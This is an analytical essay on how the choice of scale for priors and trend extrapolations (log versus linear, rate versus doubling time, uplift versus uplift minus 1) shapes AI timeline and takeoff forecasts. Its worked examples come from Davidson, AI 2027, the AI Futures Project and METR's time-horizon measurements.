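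Davidson also published a test that varied one input at a time, starting from Laplace's rule. The chance of AGI by 2036 ranged from 7% to 43% when he varied the start date, from 14% to 71% when he varied the definition of a trial, and from 0.1% to 20% when he varied the first-trial probability. He warned that these figures were untrustworthy because the other inputs stayed at Laplace's values, including a 50% chance of success on the first trial. With a realistic first-trial probability, the ranges for the start date and the definition are much smaller, so the results of a one-at-a-time test can depend heavily on the values chosen for the other inputs.

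Nobody can score the forecast before 2036, but it is well below most current ones. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that prediction markets and models based on computing trends now centre on the 2030s. Davidson presented his 8% figure as a starting point for people to update with other evidence, so quoting it as a complete forecast is a misuse. He also listed the omission of evidence about recent progress among the weaknesses of his approach, so the gap between his figure and current forecasts does not refute the method.

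### The 2023 takeoff model

Davidson's 2023 report extended Cotra's approach by modeling how investment in AI research grows as AI becomes more useful and how AI speeds up its own development. It also forecast takeoff, which Davidson defined as the time between AI that could readily do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy and AI that could do all of them.

One key input is how much more effective compute the second kind of AI needs than the first. In the version published by Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for, his best guess was about four orders of magnitude, and he considered anything from one to eight plausible. Few people would spread probability evenly over the raw multiple, since that would put 90% of the probability above seven orders of magnitude. The range therefore makes sense as an expression of ignorance only on a log scale.

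Epoch AI coded the model, ran the simulations and built a website for them. On that site, as described in Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, readers can find

- a Monte Carlo analysis with 10,000 samples,
- an "aggressive" Monte Carlo analysis that differs only in the distribution for the computation needed to automate all tasks,
- a comparison of several scenarios, and
- an analysis of how important each input is.

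The aggressive version used a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP and gave a median date for full automation in late 2033, with about a 28% chance of reaching it before 2030. Davidson reported a similar test of takeoff. His median requirement was 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Lowering it to 10^31 raised his chance of a takeoff under one year from about 25% to 40%, and of one under three years from 50% to 70%. If he measured takeoff by the share of AI research that AI could do, instead of the share of tasks in the whole economy, the 25% chance of a takeoff under one year fell to about 10%.

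These two reruns are informative because each changes only one thing and shows the new headline result. One moves the centre of a distribution and the other redefines the output, so neither tests the scale of an input.

Epoch AI calls the importance analysis "superficial". Like any importance table, it takes each input's distribution as given. The site's playground lets readers enter their own values, but it has the same limit. They can see what happens if a doubling time is 5 months instead of 8, but not what happens if the developers' uncertainty about it is uniform over the rate. GATE, a 2025 Epoch AI model that connects AI development to the wider economy, also has an online version with adjustable inputs. The same limit applies there to any input whose value readers can change but whose distribution they can't.

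The forecast has become outdated in much the same way as Cotra's. Astral Codex Ten gives its median date for AGI as 2043 and reports that John Crox, who reviewed the model in 2025, got 2030 after replacing its growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements. The new rates moved the date 13 years earlier without any change to the model's structure.

Sarma and colleagues, in a RAND report that language models mostly drafted under human direction, call for independent teams to test influential compute-based and takeoff models, using transparent sensitivity analyses and comparisons with actual outcomes. Crox's review is a small example of such a comparison. The RAND recommendation doesn't mention the scale of the inputs, so a team could follow it fully and still publish results on only one scale.

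### Will software progress speed up or slow down?

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start their model when AI can fully automate AI research. They assume that a company can replace each human researcher with 30 AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and that the amount of computing hardware stays constant. Better software then gives the company more AI labour, which improves the software further.

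Whether this loop speeds up depends on r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. (Software "doubles" when a company gets as much benefit as it would from running twice as many copies of its AI.) If r is 2, a doubling of effort yields two doublings of software. Since AI now does the research, twice as much software means twice as much labour, so effort grows faster than the company needs to keep up the pace, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, each doubling of software takes longer than the last. In the model, every doubling of software multiplies the time needed for the next one by

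2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p measures how much a larger parallel workforce helps. With r above 1 the exponent is negative, so the doubling time shrinks. The value of r also falls steadily as software approaches its physical limits.

The Monte Carlo simulation draws four inputs.

| Input | Range | Median | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2x to 32x | 8x | Log-uniform |
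| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | Log-uniform |
| Distance to the limits of software, in years of recent AI progress | 6 to 16 | 11 | Uniform |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | Log-uniform |

The third input also amounts to a log scale, because one year of recent progress is about one order of magnitude of effective compute.

Davidson and Houlden estimate a probability of about 60% that software progress will accelerate after full automation. They also give a probability of about 60% that AI will make at least three years' worth of progress within one year, and about 20% for ten years' worth. They add that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

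The 60% for acceleration follows from the prior on r. Under a log-uniform prior, the chance that r exceeds 1 is ln(3.6) / ln(9), or 58%. A uniform prior on r over the same range gives 2.6 / 3.2, or 81%. A uniform prior on 1/r, which runs from 0.28 to 2.5, gives 32.5%. The prior on r also affects the size of the jump, as the last column of the table below shows. That column comes from running the paper's published recurrence with r at each prior's median and the other three inputs at their medians.

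| Even spread over | Median r | Chance that progress accelerates | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 2.0 | 81% | 5.1 |
| Logarithm of r | 1.2 | 58% | 3.2 |
| 1/r | 0.72 | 32.5% | 1.7 |

So the same range supports "very likely to accelerate" and "probably won't".

Researchers think in at least two of these scales. The paper uses Epoch AI's estimates of r itself, such as 1.4 for computer vision, 0.8 for computer chess and 3.5 for a class of problem-solving programs. The inverse, 1/r, is the number of doublings of research effort needed to double software once. Economists who study growth often think about a similar quantity, how much harder new ideas become to find as a field advances. In the model, the parameter β represents that difficulty and equals p/r, so if p is known, a flat prior on β is a flat prior on 1/r.

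In an appendix, Davidson and Houlden raise the objection that β is more fundamental than r and that they should perhaps have sampled β instead. They answer that their best evidence comes from comparing the growth of research inputs with the growth of outputs, which bears directly on r. They don't expect a more sophisticated procedure to change their main conclusion much, but they don't run one. Their answer is a good reason to let the evidence constrain r, but it doesn't determine how to spread the remaining uncertainty, because measuring the ratio of outputs to inputs also measures its inverse.

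There is a better defence of the 58%, which the paper doesn't make. The authors did not begin with the range. They began with Epoch AI's estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and adjusted it in five steps:

1. They doubled it to 2.8, because more efficient training also makes AI more capable.
2. They raised it to about 4 to allow for improvements made after training.
3. They lowered it to about 3, because the computation available for experiments would stop growing.
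4. They multiplied it by 9/16, giving 1.7, because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware to exploit.
5. They subtracted 0.5, giving 1.2, because returns would worsen before full automation arrived.

They then set the limits at 0.4 and 3.6, one third of the result and three times it. Most of these steps are multiplications, so their errors multiply too, which favours a log scale. The steps also give a reason to keep the median at 1.2 on any scale. With that median, half the probability lies between 0.4 and 1.2, and the chance of acceleration (r above 1) is 62.5% if each half is flat in r, 58% if it is log-uniform and 55% if it is flat in 1/r. The choice of scale therefore changes that chance by less than 8 points for a reader who trusts the median, but by almost 50 points for a reader who accepts only the range.

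The results depend heavily on the five steps, which rest partly on judgment. Doubling the last adjustment would lower the median to about 0.7 and the chance of acceleration to 34%. Leaving out the hardware adjustment in step 4, and scaling step 5 to match, would raise the median to 2.1 and the chance to 84%. The paper shows how the simulated path of progress changes with r, but it does not recalculate the headline probabilities with different adjustments.

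The paper does report two variants of the whole model. The first accounts for the time needed to retrain AI systems and barely changes the results. The second lets AI speed up research gradually before full automation. This variant simulates the worsening of returns, so it drops step 5 and uses a median of 1.7 for r. It also raises the distance to the limits from 6–16 years to 9–19 years. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years in one rises from 17% to 32%. Both variants test the structure of the model, and the second also changes two priors at once, so a reader can't tell how much of the increase comes from r.

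The authors trust their estimate of the distance to the limits of software less than any other input. They added up possible improvements over human learning, such as better data and learning algorithms, and got 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. They cut the top to 10 because they thought they might have counted some gains twice, then added 2 to 6 for the gap between AI and human learning, which gave a range of 6 to 16. Without the cut, the range would be 6 to 20, and the chance that the limits are more than 10 orders of magnitude away would rise from 60% to 71%. The authors treat a distance of more than 10 as a condition for ten years of progress in one year. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, one of the authors agreed that the uncertainty about this input is much wider than the simulated range, and that a wider range would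 put more probability on very dramatic outcomes.

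## How did the AI 2027 and AI Futures models handle the choice of scale?

The AI Futures Project's models prompted open disputes about the choice of scale, though the people arguing rarely called it that. They disagreed about the shape of a prior on doubling times and about whether time horizons grow exponentially or faster. In 2026 the project also began extrapolating the uplift that AI gives programmers, and had to decide which version of that quantity grows steadily.

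### The April 2025 model

*AI 2027*, which the project published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI automates its own development and soon far surpasses human ability. A supporting document forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. The forecast used two methods, and the simpler one extended METR's time-horizon trend:

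1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes at an 80% success rate.
2. Draw a doubling time, with a median of about 4.5 months and an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.
3. Draw the time horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's median was 10 years of work, and a co-author's was six weeks.
4. Choose a growth curve. Exponential and superexponential growth each got 40–45% of the probability, and slower growth got the rest.
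5. Add a few months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough.
6. Shorten the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

The second method started from the date when AI would reach the top score on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. It then estimated how long AI would take to get from there to real work at a leading company.

Both methods drew most of their inputs from log-normal distributions, which are bell curves over the logarithm of a quantity. If the doubling time is log-normal, so is the rate, so the forecasters did not have to choose between those two scales. The drawback is that the stated interval fixes the median at the geometric mean of its endpoints. Lifland's 80% interval for the required time horizon ran from 1 month to 1,200 years, which gives a median of 10 years.

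### Log-normal or inverse Gaussian?

In the second method, the prior on the doubling time after RE-Bench had a 10th percentile of 0.5 months and a 90th of 18 months. One critic argued that a log-normal gives far too much probability to very short doubling times, and proposed an inverse Gaussian distribution with the same mean and variance instead. An inverse Gaussian describes how long a fluctuating process with steady average growth takes to reach a set level, so it is a natural model for a doubling time.

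Lifland replied that a log-normal doubling-time prior and its matched inverse Gaussian looked very similar when he plotted them. He was right about the first method's prior, whose 80% interval spans a factor of 3.6. The critic then narrowed the objection to the second prior, whose interval spans a factor of 36.

The log-normal has a median of 3.0 months, but a few very long doubling times raise its mean to 8.0 months.

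| Prior on the doubling time | Chance below 0.1 months | Chance below 0.5 months | Chance below 1 month | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 0.7% | 10% | 22% | 3.0 months |
| Inverse Gaussian, same mean and variance | 0.03% | 12% | 29% | 2.1 months |

The critic was right about very short doubling times, since the log-normal makes one under three days more than 20 times as likely as the inverse Gaussian does. But the inverse Gaussian gives more probability to doubling times below any cut-off from about 11 days to a year, and its median is almost a third lower. Replacing the log-normal with the inverse Gaussian would therefore make the middle of the forecast earlier, whereas a reader of the original complaint would expect it to become later.

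The critic's better argument was that the spread was implausible. An inverse Gaussian with a mean of 8 months and a much smaller variance would have a median of 5 months or more, which would move the forecast later. This objection concerns how much the forecasters knew, and it would apply to a prior of any shape.

AI 2027 and its critic also modelled different kinds of uncertainty, which the critic acknowledged might matter. An inverse Gaussian fits a process with known average growth and random timing. The AI 2027 prior mostly represented uncertainty about the average growth, and the mathematics of random processes doesn't determine which distribution should represent that uncertainty.

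Nobody in the exchange reran the forecast with flat priors on different scales. If 0.5 and 18 months were hard limits, the median doubling time would be 9.3 months with a flat prior on the doubling time, 3.0 months with a log-uniform prior and 1.0 month with a flat prior on the rate. The gap between the two bell-shaped priors is small in comparison.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Another critic varied the starting time horizon and concluded that the forecast barely changed. With a start of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the most likely arrival date was still around the middle of 2026, although the median moved to 2035. Lifland replied that the medians in the critic's chart ranged from 2027 to 2035, which he considered a large difference.

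The cause was the superexponential curve, in which each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one is shorter by a fraction α, then n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − α)ⁿ) / α months.

The total never exceeds T₀/α, however large n gets. With T₀ = 4.5 months and α = 0.1, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. For later dates the formula returns complex numbers, so it gives no forecast for 2030.

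The table gives the time needed to reach a 10-year horizon, counted as 20,000 working hours. It leaves out any speed-up from AI doing AI research.

| Each doubling is shorter by | Months from a 15-minute start | Months from a 15-nanosecond start |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 73.3 | 234.4 |
| 5% | 51.0 | 83.8 |
| 10% | 36.9 | 44.8 |
| 20% | 21.9 | 22.5 |

Starting at 15 nanoseconds delays arrival by more than 13 years under exponential growth, but by 8 months under the model's superexponential curve. The superexponential runs had 40–45% of the weight and arrived earliest, so they largely determined the first half of the forecast. Lifland agreed that the model probably behaved wrongly at very short starting horizons. He explained that the 10% figure suited AI's horizon in 2025, and that forecasters would have given a strong acceleration a much lower probability if AI had started from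 nanoseconds.

That defence is reasonable for the extreme test, but it doesn't address the main weakness. The critic wanted a prominent statement in the write-up that the superexponential assumption largely determined the headline result, and wanted it to show how the result changed when that assumption changed. Lifland accepted the first point. He responded to the second by saying that a more rigorous study would have taken much longer and probably reached similar conclusions about whether 2027 was plausible.

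A computational physicist then published a long critique of the model and its code. It pointed out that the starting horizon had no uncertainty, although METR's own chart showed wide error bars, and neither did the 10% shortening. It also questioned the reasons for preferring this curve:

- The forecasters had argued that the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it made the trend steeper. The critique replied that correcting for this delay makes recent growth slower.
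- They had guessed that going from one-week to one-year tasks might be about twice as easy as going from one hour to one week. Each of those steps is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the guess fits the 10% figure. The critique doubted the guess itself, because AI has far more training examples of short tasks than of long ones.
- METR's data for 2024 and 2025 showed faster growth than before, but many curves could fit so few points, and the speed-up might have been a one-time gain.

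With the inputs at their medians, the exponential version gave September 2028 and the superexponential version gave January 2027, so the choice of curve moved the date by 20 months. The stated probabilities of the two curves were about equal.

In its reply, the project team conceded several errors but defended the curve. Fixing a bug in how the code interpolated the AI research speed-up moved the median 9 months later. Together, the corrections, including those from the earlier critic, moved Lifland's median in the first method from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. But the team concluded that it should have given superexponential growth more weight than the original 45%.

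The main argument for faster-than-exponential growth was that an AI better than humans at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, and a time horizon can only become infinite in finite time if it grows faster than exponentially. A second argument was that long tasks depend more on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that can do a 1,000-year task should need little extra skill for a 2,000-year one.

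The project defined the length of a task as the time a human needs to do it, and conceded that this argument depends on that definition. Some people who disagree prefer a more intrinsic measure, such as the number of steps or subtasks. There is no obvious reason for a step count to become infinite when AI overtakes people, so the dispute about the curve is partly about which scale to use to measure ability.

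The shortening per doubling can also be expressed on different scales. Suppose a forecaster thinks it lies between 5% and 20%. The middle of that range, 12.5%, takes the horizon from 15 minutes to 10 years in 32 months. The same range can be written as the time until the horizon becomes infinite, 22.5 to 90 months. The middle is then 56 months, which corresponds to a shortening of 8% and takes the horizon from 15 minutes to 10 years in 42 months. Lifland said he had tried making the shortening uncertain and that, judging by eye, it changed little. Such a test would not reveal a 10-month shift caused by changing the scale unless it also moved the middle of the distribution.

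### The December 2025 model

At the end of 2025, the project replaced that year's model with the one described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which has three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff. The second ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which matches the top human researcher in "research taste", the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them. The third covers AI improving itself until it reaches superintelligence.

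The new model still relied on METR's time horizons. Forecasters chose the time horizon that an Automated Coder would need, and the model converted it into an amount of effective compute. Growth in computing power, human labour and AI's own contribution to research then determined when a company would reach that amount. The project's forecast for full coding automation moved 3 to 5 years later, mainly because the project changed how it modelled AI's contribution before full automation. Improvements to the model had changed the authors' views more than new evidence had.

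The model also kept the superexponential assumption, but as an input that users could change. This input sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the last, measured in effective compute. Growth is exponential at a value of 1, while doublings get progressively easier below 1 and harder above it. Ten doublings take 6.5 times the effort of the first doubling at a value of 0.9, 10 times at 1 and 15.9 times at 1.1.

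The forecast is extremely sensitive to this input. According to Thomas Kwa of METR, varying it alone moves the arrival of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. Kokotajlo ran the exponential version and got 2034. The median with Lifland's inputs was late 2030, before he adjusted it for factors outside the model. A website where readers can change this input is more useful than most interactive models, because changing it is close to changing the scale.

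Choosing a scale is even harder for some inputs to the takeoff part of the model. One is how many times faster research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour and experiments were the only remaining bottleneck. Its 90% interval runs from 2.0 to 201, with a midpoint of about 100 on a linear scale and 20 on a logarithmic one.

People who think about bottlenecks use a third scale, the share of research time that would remain if coding took no time. This share is the inverse of the speed-up, so the interval runs from 50% down to 0.5%. Its middle is about 25%, which corresponds to a speed-up of only 4x. So a forecaster who claims ignorance about the speed-up expects unlimited coding to help research greatly, while one who claims ignorance about the bottleneck expects experiments to hold research back severely.

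By April 2026 the project had shortened its doubling time. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from 3 years to 1 year, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That threefold cut removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months at 4 months per doubling if growth is exponential. The exponent matters much more than the threshold in this kind of model, which is useful because the threshold is harder to estimate.

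### A smaller model with eight inputs

Kwa wrote METR's timelines model, published in February 2026, which uses eight inputs to forecast when AI will automate 99% of AI research. The note on the model plots how the forecast date changes with its inputs, so readers can see which guesses matter. Lifland objected that the model was too confident.

Its triangular priors may make it overconfident, because a triangular distribution gives no probability to values beyond its limits. If the true value of an input is outside those limits, as it was for algorithmic progress in Cotra's model, a sensitivity plot that only covers values within them won't reveal the problem.

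The input for the slowness of automation shows how much the choice of scale matters. In the note, the automated share of research follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effective compute grows. Going from 50% to 99% automation takes about 4.6 times as many orders of magnitude of compute growth as going from 50% to 73%. At the middle of the range for slowness, 2.85, effective compute has to grow by 5.7 orders of magnitude. Expressing the same range as the ease of automation and taking its middle lowers the requirement to 4.4 orders of magnitude.

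At the 10.7x annual growth in effective compute measured for 2020 to 2025, those take 5.5 and 4.3 years. The model's feedback from AI research would shorten both. At the same growth rate, the limits of the range, 1.5 and 4.2, correspond to 2.9 and 8.1 years. The choice of scale therefore moves the central case by 1.2 years, compared with 5.2 years between the limits. A sensitivity plot over the whole range shows the 5.2-year difference, but it shows the 1.2-year shift only if both midpoints are marked.

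### Why "uplift minus 1" is a choice of scale

In August 2026 the project found a way to avoid time horizons. Lifland and colleagues wanted to avoid them because nobody knows what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and because people disagree strongly about how superexponential the trend in time horizons is. They could now estimate the effective compute an Automated Coder would need from either AI companies' revenue or coding uplift, and they preferred coding uplift.

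They extended the trend in uplift minus 1, not in uplift itself. Suppose uplift rose from 1.4x to 1.8x over the last five months. Uplift minus 1 then doubled, from 0.4 to 0.8. To reach an uplift of 10x, it must grow from 0.8 to 9, which takes log₂(9/0.8) ≈ 3.5 doublings, or about 17 months at five months each.

Now suppose that uplift itself grows exponentially. It rose by a factor of 1.8/1.4 = 1.286 in five months, so it doubles every 13.8 months. Going from 1.8 to 10 takes log₂(10/1.8) = 2.5 doublings, or 34 months. The two forecasters use the same measurements and threshold, and both assume steady exponential growth, but one expects to wait twice as long.

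An uplift of 1.8x means that a task takes 1/1.8, or 56%, of the time it used to, so AI saves 44%. One forecaster might extend uplift in a straight line, and another might instead extend the share of time saved that way.

| What grows steadily | Months from 1.8x to 10x | Months from 1.8x to 20x |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time saved, in a straight line | 14 | 16 |
| Uplift minus 1, exponentially | 17 | 23 |
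| Uplift, exponentially | 34 | 48 |
| Uplift, in a straight line | 103 | 228 |

The straight lines are poor candidates. A straight line in the share of time saved would pass 100%, the maximum possible, within 18 months. A straight line in uplift assumes that AI's help to programmers grows by the same absolute amount every month, which does not fit the exponential growth of other measures of AI ability.

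Of the two exponential versions, the one for uplift minus 1 is better justified, because uplift has a natural starting point of 1, when AI gives no help. If uplift itself grew exponentially, AI would have given 1.09x five months before it gave 1.4x, and 0.85x five months before that, which means it would have slowed programmers down. If uplift minus 1 grew exponentially, the values for those dates would be 1.2x and 1.1x, and earlier values would approach 1x without falling below it.

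A second reason to extrapolate uplift minus 1 applies if the share of time that AI saves is expected to follow a logistic curve, the usual S-shape for the spread of a new technology. If s is that share, uplift is 1/(1 − s), so uplift minus 1 is s/(1 − s), the ratio of time saved to time still needed. This ratio is the odds form of s, and it grows exponentially when s follows a logistic curve.

These arguments are about the trend's past and its shape, and neither shows that its recent pace will last. Data should show fairly soon whether uplift or uplift minus 1 is growing exponentially. Five months after reaching 1.8x, uplift should be 2.3x in the first case and 2.6x in the second. Programmers' self-reports are too imprecise to distinguish those figures, but the gap widens to 3.0x versus 4.2x after ten months.

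The choice of scale also affects the project's published forecast. Kokotajlo's inputs for his May 2028 date imply that uplift rose from 1.5x to 2x in the five months before August. If uplift itself grew exponentially at that rate, it would double every 12 months and reach his 20x threshold 40 months after August, in December 2029, which is 19 months later than his date.

Revenue has a simpler scale, since it can start at zero and forecasters usually extrapolate it exponentially. In the December 2025 post, the project started from annual revenue of about $20 billion for a leading AI company, growing 4.1x a year, and extrapolated to $100 trillion at the end of 2031. The uncertain part is the threshold, because nobody knows what revenue corresponds to general AI. Lowering it from $100 trillion to $10 trillion makes the date 1.6 years earlier.

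The AI Futures Project said in August that its timelines had become only slightly shorter, but that it felt somewhat more confident because its evidence had improved. Using several methods helps, because an error in the time-horizon data no longer affects all of them. But the disagreement about superexponential growth remains. It is now a choice between uplift and uplift minus 1, which a forecaster can make when defining the variable without ever discussing it.

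### The update of November 2026

Less than three months later, in the update of 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all forecast that a SAR would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, the most bullish model run, Kokotajlo's, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement quoted by thezvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

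The biggest influence on the update was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. The update's estimate that AI alone has sped up progress by 1.7x is inferred from these figures.

Dividing a 2x acceleration among its causes also requires choosing a scale. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase from 1 to 2, its contribution is 1 + 0.8 = 1.8x. If it accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is 2^0.8 = 1.74x. Alternatively, if the other causes account for 20% of the increase from 1 to 2, they contribute 1.2x, and AI must contribute the remaining factor of 2/1.2 = 1.67x. The published figure of 1.7x matches the last two results after rounding, but not the first.

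The choice among the three readings hardly matters at a total of 2x, but it matters more at the upper end of METR's range. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3x to 3x, and a total of 3x gives 2.6x, 2.4x and 2.1x under the three readings.

The update used several methods to forecast the arrival of a SAR.

| Method | Forecast for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match 1.7x | February 2027 |
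| Straight-line extrapolation of research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Software research uplift per point of a benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of a software-driven takeoff | During 2027 |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported labour uplift | Mid-2028 |

The update gives July and September as the dates for research taste, depending only on whether uncertainty about the inputs is included. For uplift per benchmark point, one date assumes that self-reported uplift is accurate, and the other assumes that all the speed-up came in the last 12 months. Davidson's result assumes that software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

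Most of these methods extrapolate a different quantity, and their dates span about 16 months. This is the closest the project has come to publishing a forecast on several scales. The latest date comes from the most familiar curve, an exponential in uplift. The project thinks this date may be too conservative, partly because the method leaves out further automation, but also warns that programmers' self-reports may be too optimistic.

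A straight-line trend in research taste requires a unit in which equal steps mean equal progress. The project defines its milestones by comparing an AI's taste with that of human researchers. For example, the milestone after SAR is an AI whose lead over the company's top researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the median one. If taste were measured by how much progress each experiment yields, the same trend would generally curve.

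The August choice between uplift and its excess over 1 also applies to the new evidence. One version of the filtered model assumes that AI sped up overall progress by 1.2x in May 2026 and 1.7x in November. If the excess over 1 grows exponentially, it rose from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months and doubles every 3.3 months. The acceleration would then reach 10x, a round number chosen only for illustration, around November 2027. If the acceleration itself grows exponentially, it doubles every 12 months and reaches 10x in mid-2029. Using 1.8x instead of 1.7x for November 2026 moves the November 2027 date by less than two months, so how AI's share is split matters far less here than which quantity is extrapolated.

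The filtered AI Futures Model deserves the most caution. It keeps the existing model and its input distributions but discards every simulated run that did not match METR's estimate. Before the report, the probability of an acceleration of 1.7x or more by November 2026 was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version. The new forecast therefore comes from a small, improbable part of the old one, where the shape of the priors matters most.

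Several inputs could explain a surprising 1.7x. Coding might be closer to full automation than the forecasters thought, or AI's research taste might be better. These explanations fit the same observation but lead to different futures, and the priors determine how many of the surviving runs belong to each. In the toy model, a doubling time close to 3 months is four times as likely under the prior that is flat in the rate as under the prior that is flat in months. If a fast doubling time were one of two possible explanations of an observation, changing the scale would change the odds between them fourfold.

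The authors did test filtering on more evidence. Requiring the runs to match 1.2x in May as well as 1.7x in November made the forecast slower, because runs that match only the November figure typically grow faster between the two months. They also listed possible reasons why the model had been wrong, including its inputs and structure, and called this analysis highly preliminary. They did not report rerunning the filter with the same input ranges on other scales.

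Some readers accept the direction of the update but think it went too far. The blogger thezvi puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and says that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can change the date dramatically. Naam rejects the extrapolations more broadly in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that OpenAI's own data on real work show much shorter time horizons. He reports that, at an 80% success rate, those horizons grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than either the *AI 2027* scenario or an extension of METR's chart predicted.

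## Do the measurements behind the forecasts carry scale choices of their own?

Forecasters treat time horizons and estimates of the pace of progress at Anthropic as data, but the people who produce those figures also choose scales. They decide how to measure the length of a task, which success rate to report and what unit to use for progress. These choices can change a forecast as much as the choice of prior does.

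### How passes and fails become a time horizon

METR's test suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Each task has a length, which is the time a skilled human needs to do it. An AI model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR records every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then assumes that the model's chance of success at a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

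and finds the values of h and β that best fit the record. The value of h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, so it is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR fits a logistic curve relating an AI's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. On this curve, going from 5 to 10 minutes lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from 5 to 10 hours. A logarithmic scale suits tasks that run from one second to more than 20 hours, but success may not follow this particular curve. METR also uses a logarithmic average (the geometric mean) when several people have timed the same task. If one took 2 hours and another took 8, the task counts as 4 hours long, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

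For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. The fitted curve gives a 98% chance of success on one-minute tasks and 37% on 30-hour tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so the data hardly constrain the upper end of the curve.

### Refitting one model many ways

In a note of 20 March 2026, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR tested how much these choices matter. It focused on Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time, so its estimate depended most on assumptions about the end of the suite.

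The note followed a correction to the fitting procedure. Until 3 March, the procedure had penalized steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to lower the horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, so it made progress look slightly faster than the data supported.

METR then replaced the logistic curve itself. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, which the standard curve treats as almost impossible, and the fit became shallower to accommodate those failures. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. The alternatives included

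- a ceiling of 99.5% on the chance of success, to allow for occasional slips,
- a Cauchy curve, which makes failures on easy tasks much less surprising,
- a Weibull curve, borrowed from the analysis of survival times, and
- fits that assume no formula, such as a rolling average over tasks within a factor of two in length.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon varied by about 1.5x across the reasonable methods, and its 80% horizon varied by about 2x. Other models generally varied less.

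The choice of tasks had an effect of similar size. About 15% of the suite is public, so a developer could train on those tasks. Removing them changed most models' 50% horizons by only 5–10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from a few tasks in RE-Bench, the test of AI research engineering. Opus 4.5 had passed four of them between 0% and 50% of the time, while Opus 4.6 passed three of those every time and the fourth 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the result simply shows how much a few tasks can matter.

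The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimated that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about 3x of a task's true length. Where nobody had a successful timed attempt, METR used researchers' guesses, and it estimated that 80% of those fall within 4x. The longest lengths in a noisy list are probably overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the best models. To estimate this effect, METR added more noise to the lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no noise.

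| Method, for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes passed | about 9 h |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Standard curve, adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Standard curve, private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

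The noise adjustment is the shakiest of these. METR could not rule out any correction between 0% and 60%.

METR compared the curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time, fitting each curve to the rest and checking its predictions for the hidden family. The logistic curve with one slope shared by all models did best, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model mostly adds noise. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, roughly a fifth here, so both horizons grow at the same rate and a forecaster does not have to decide which trend to extend.

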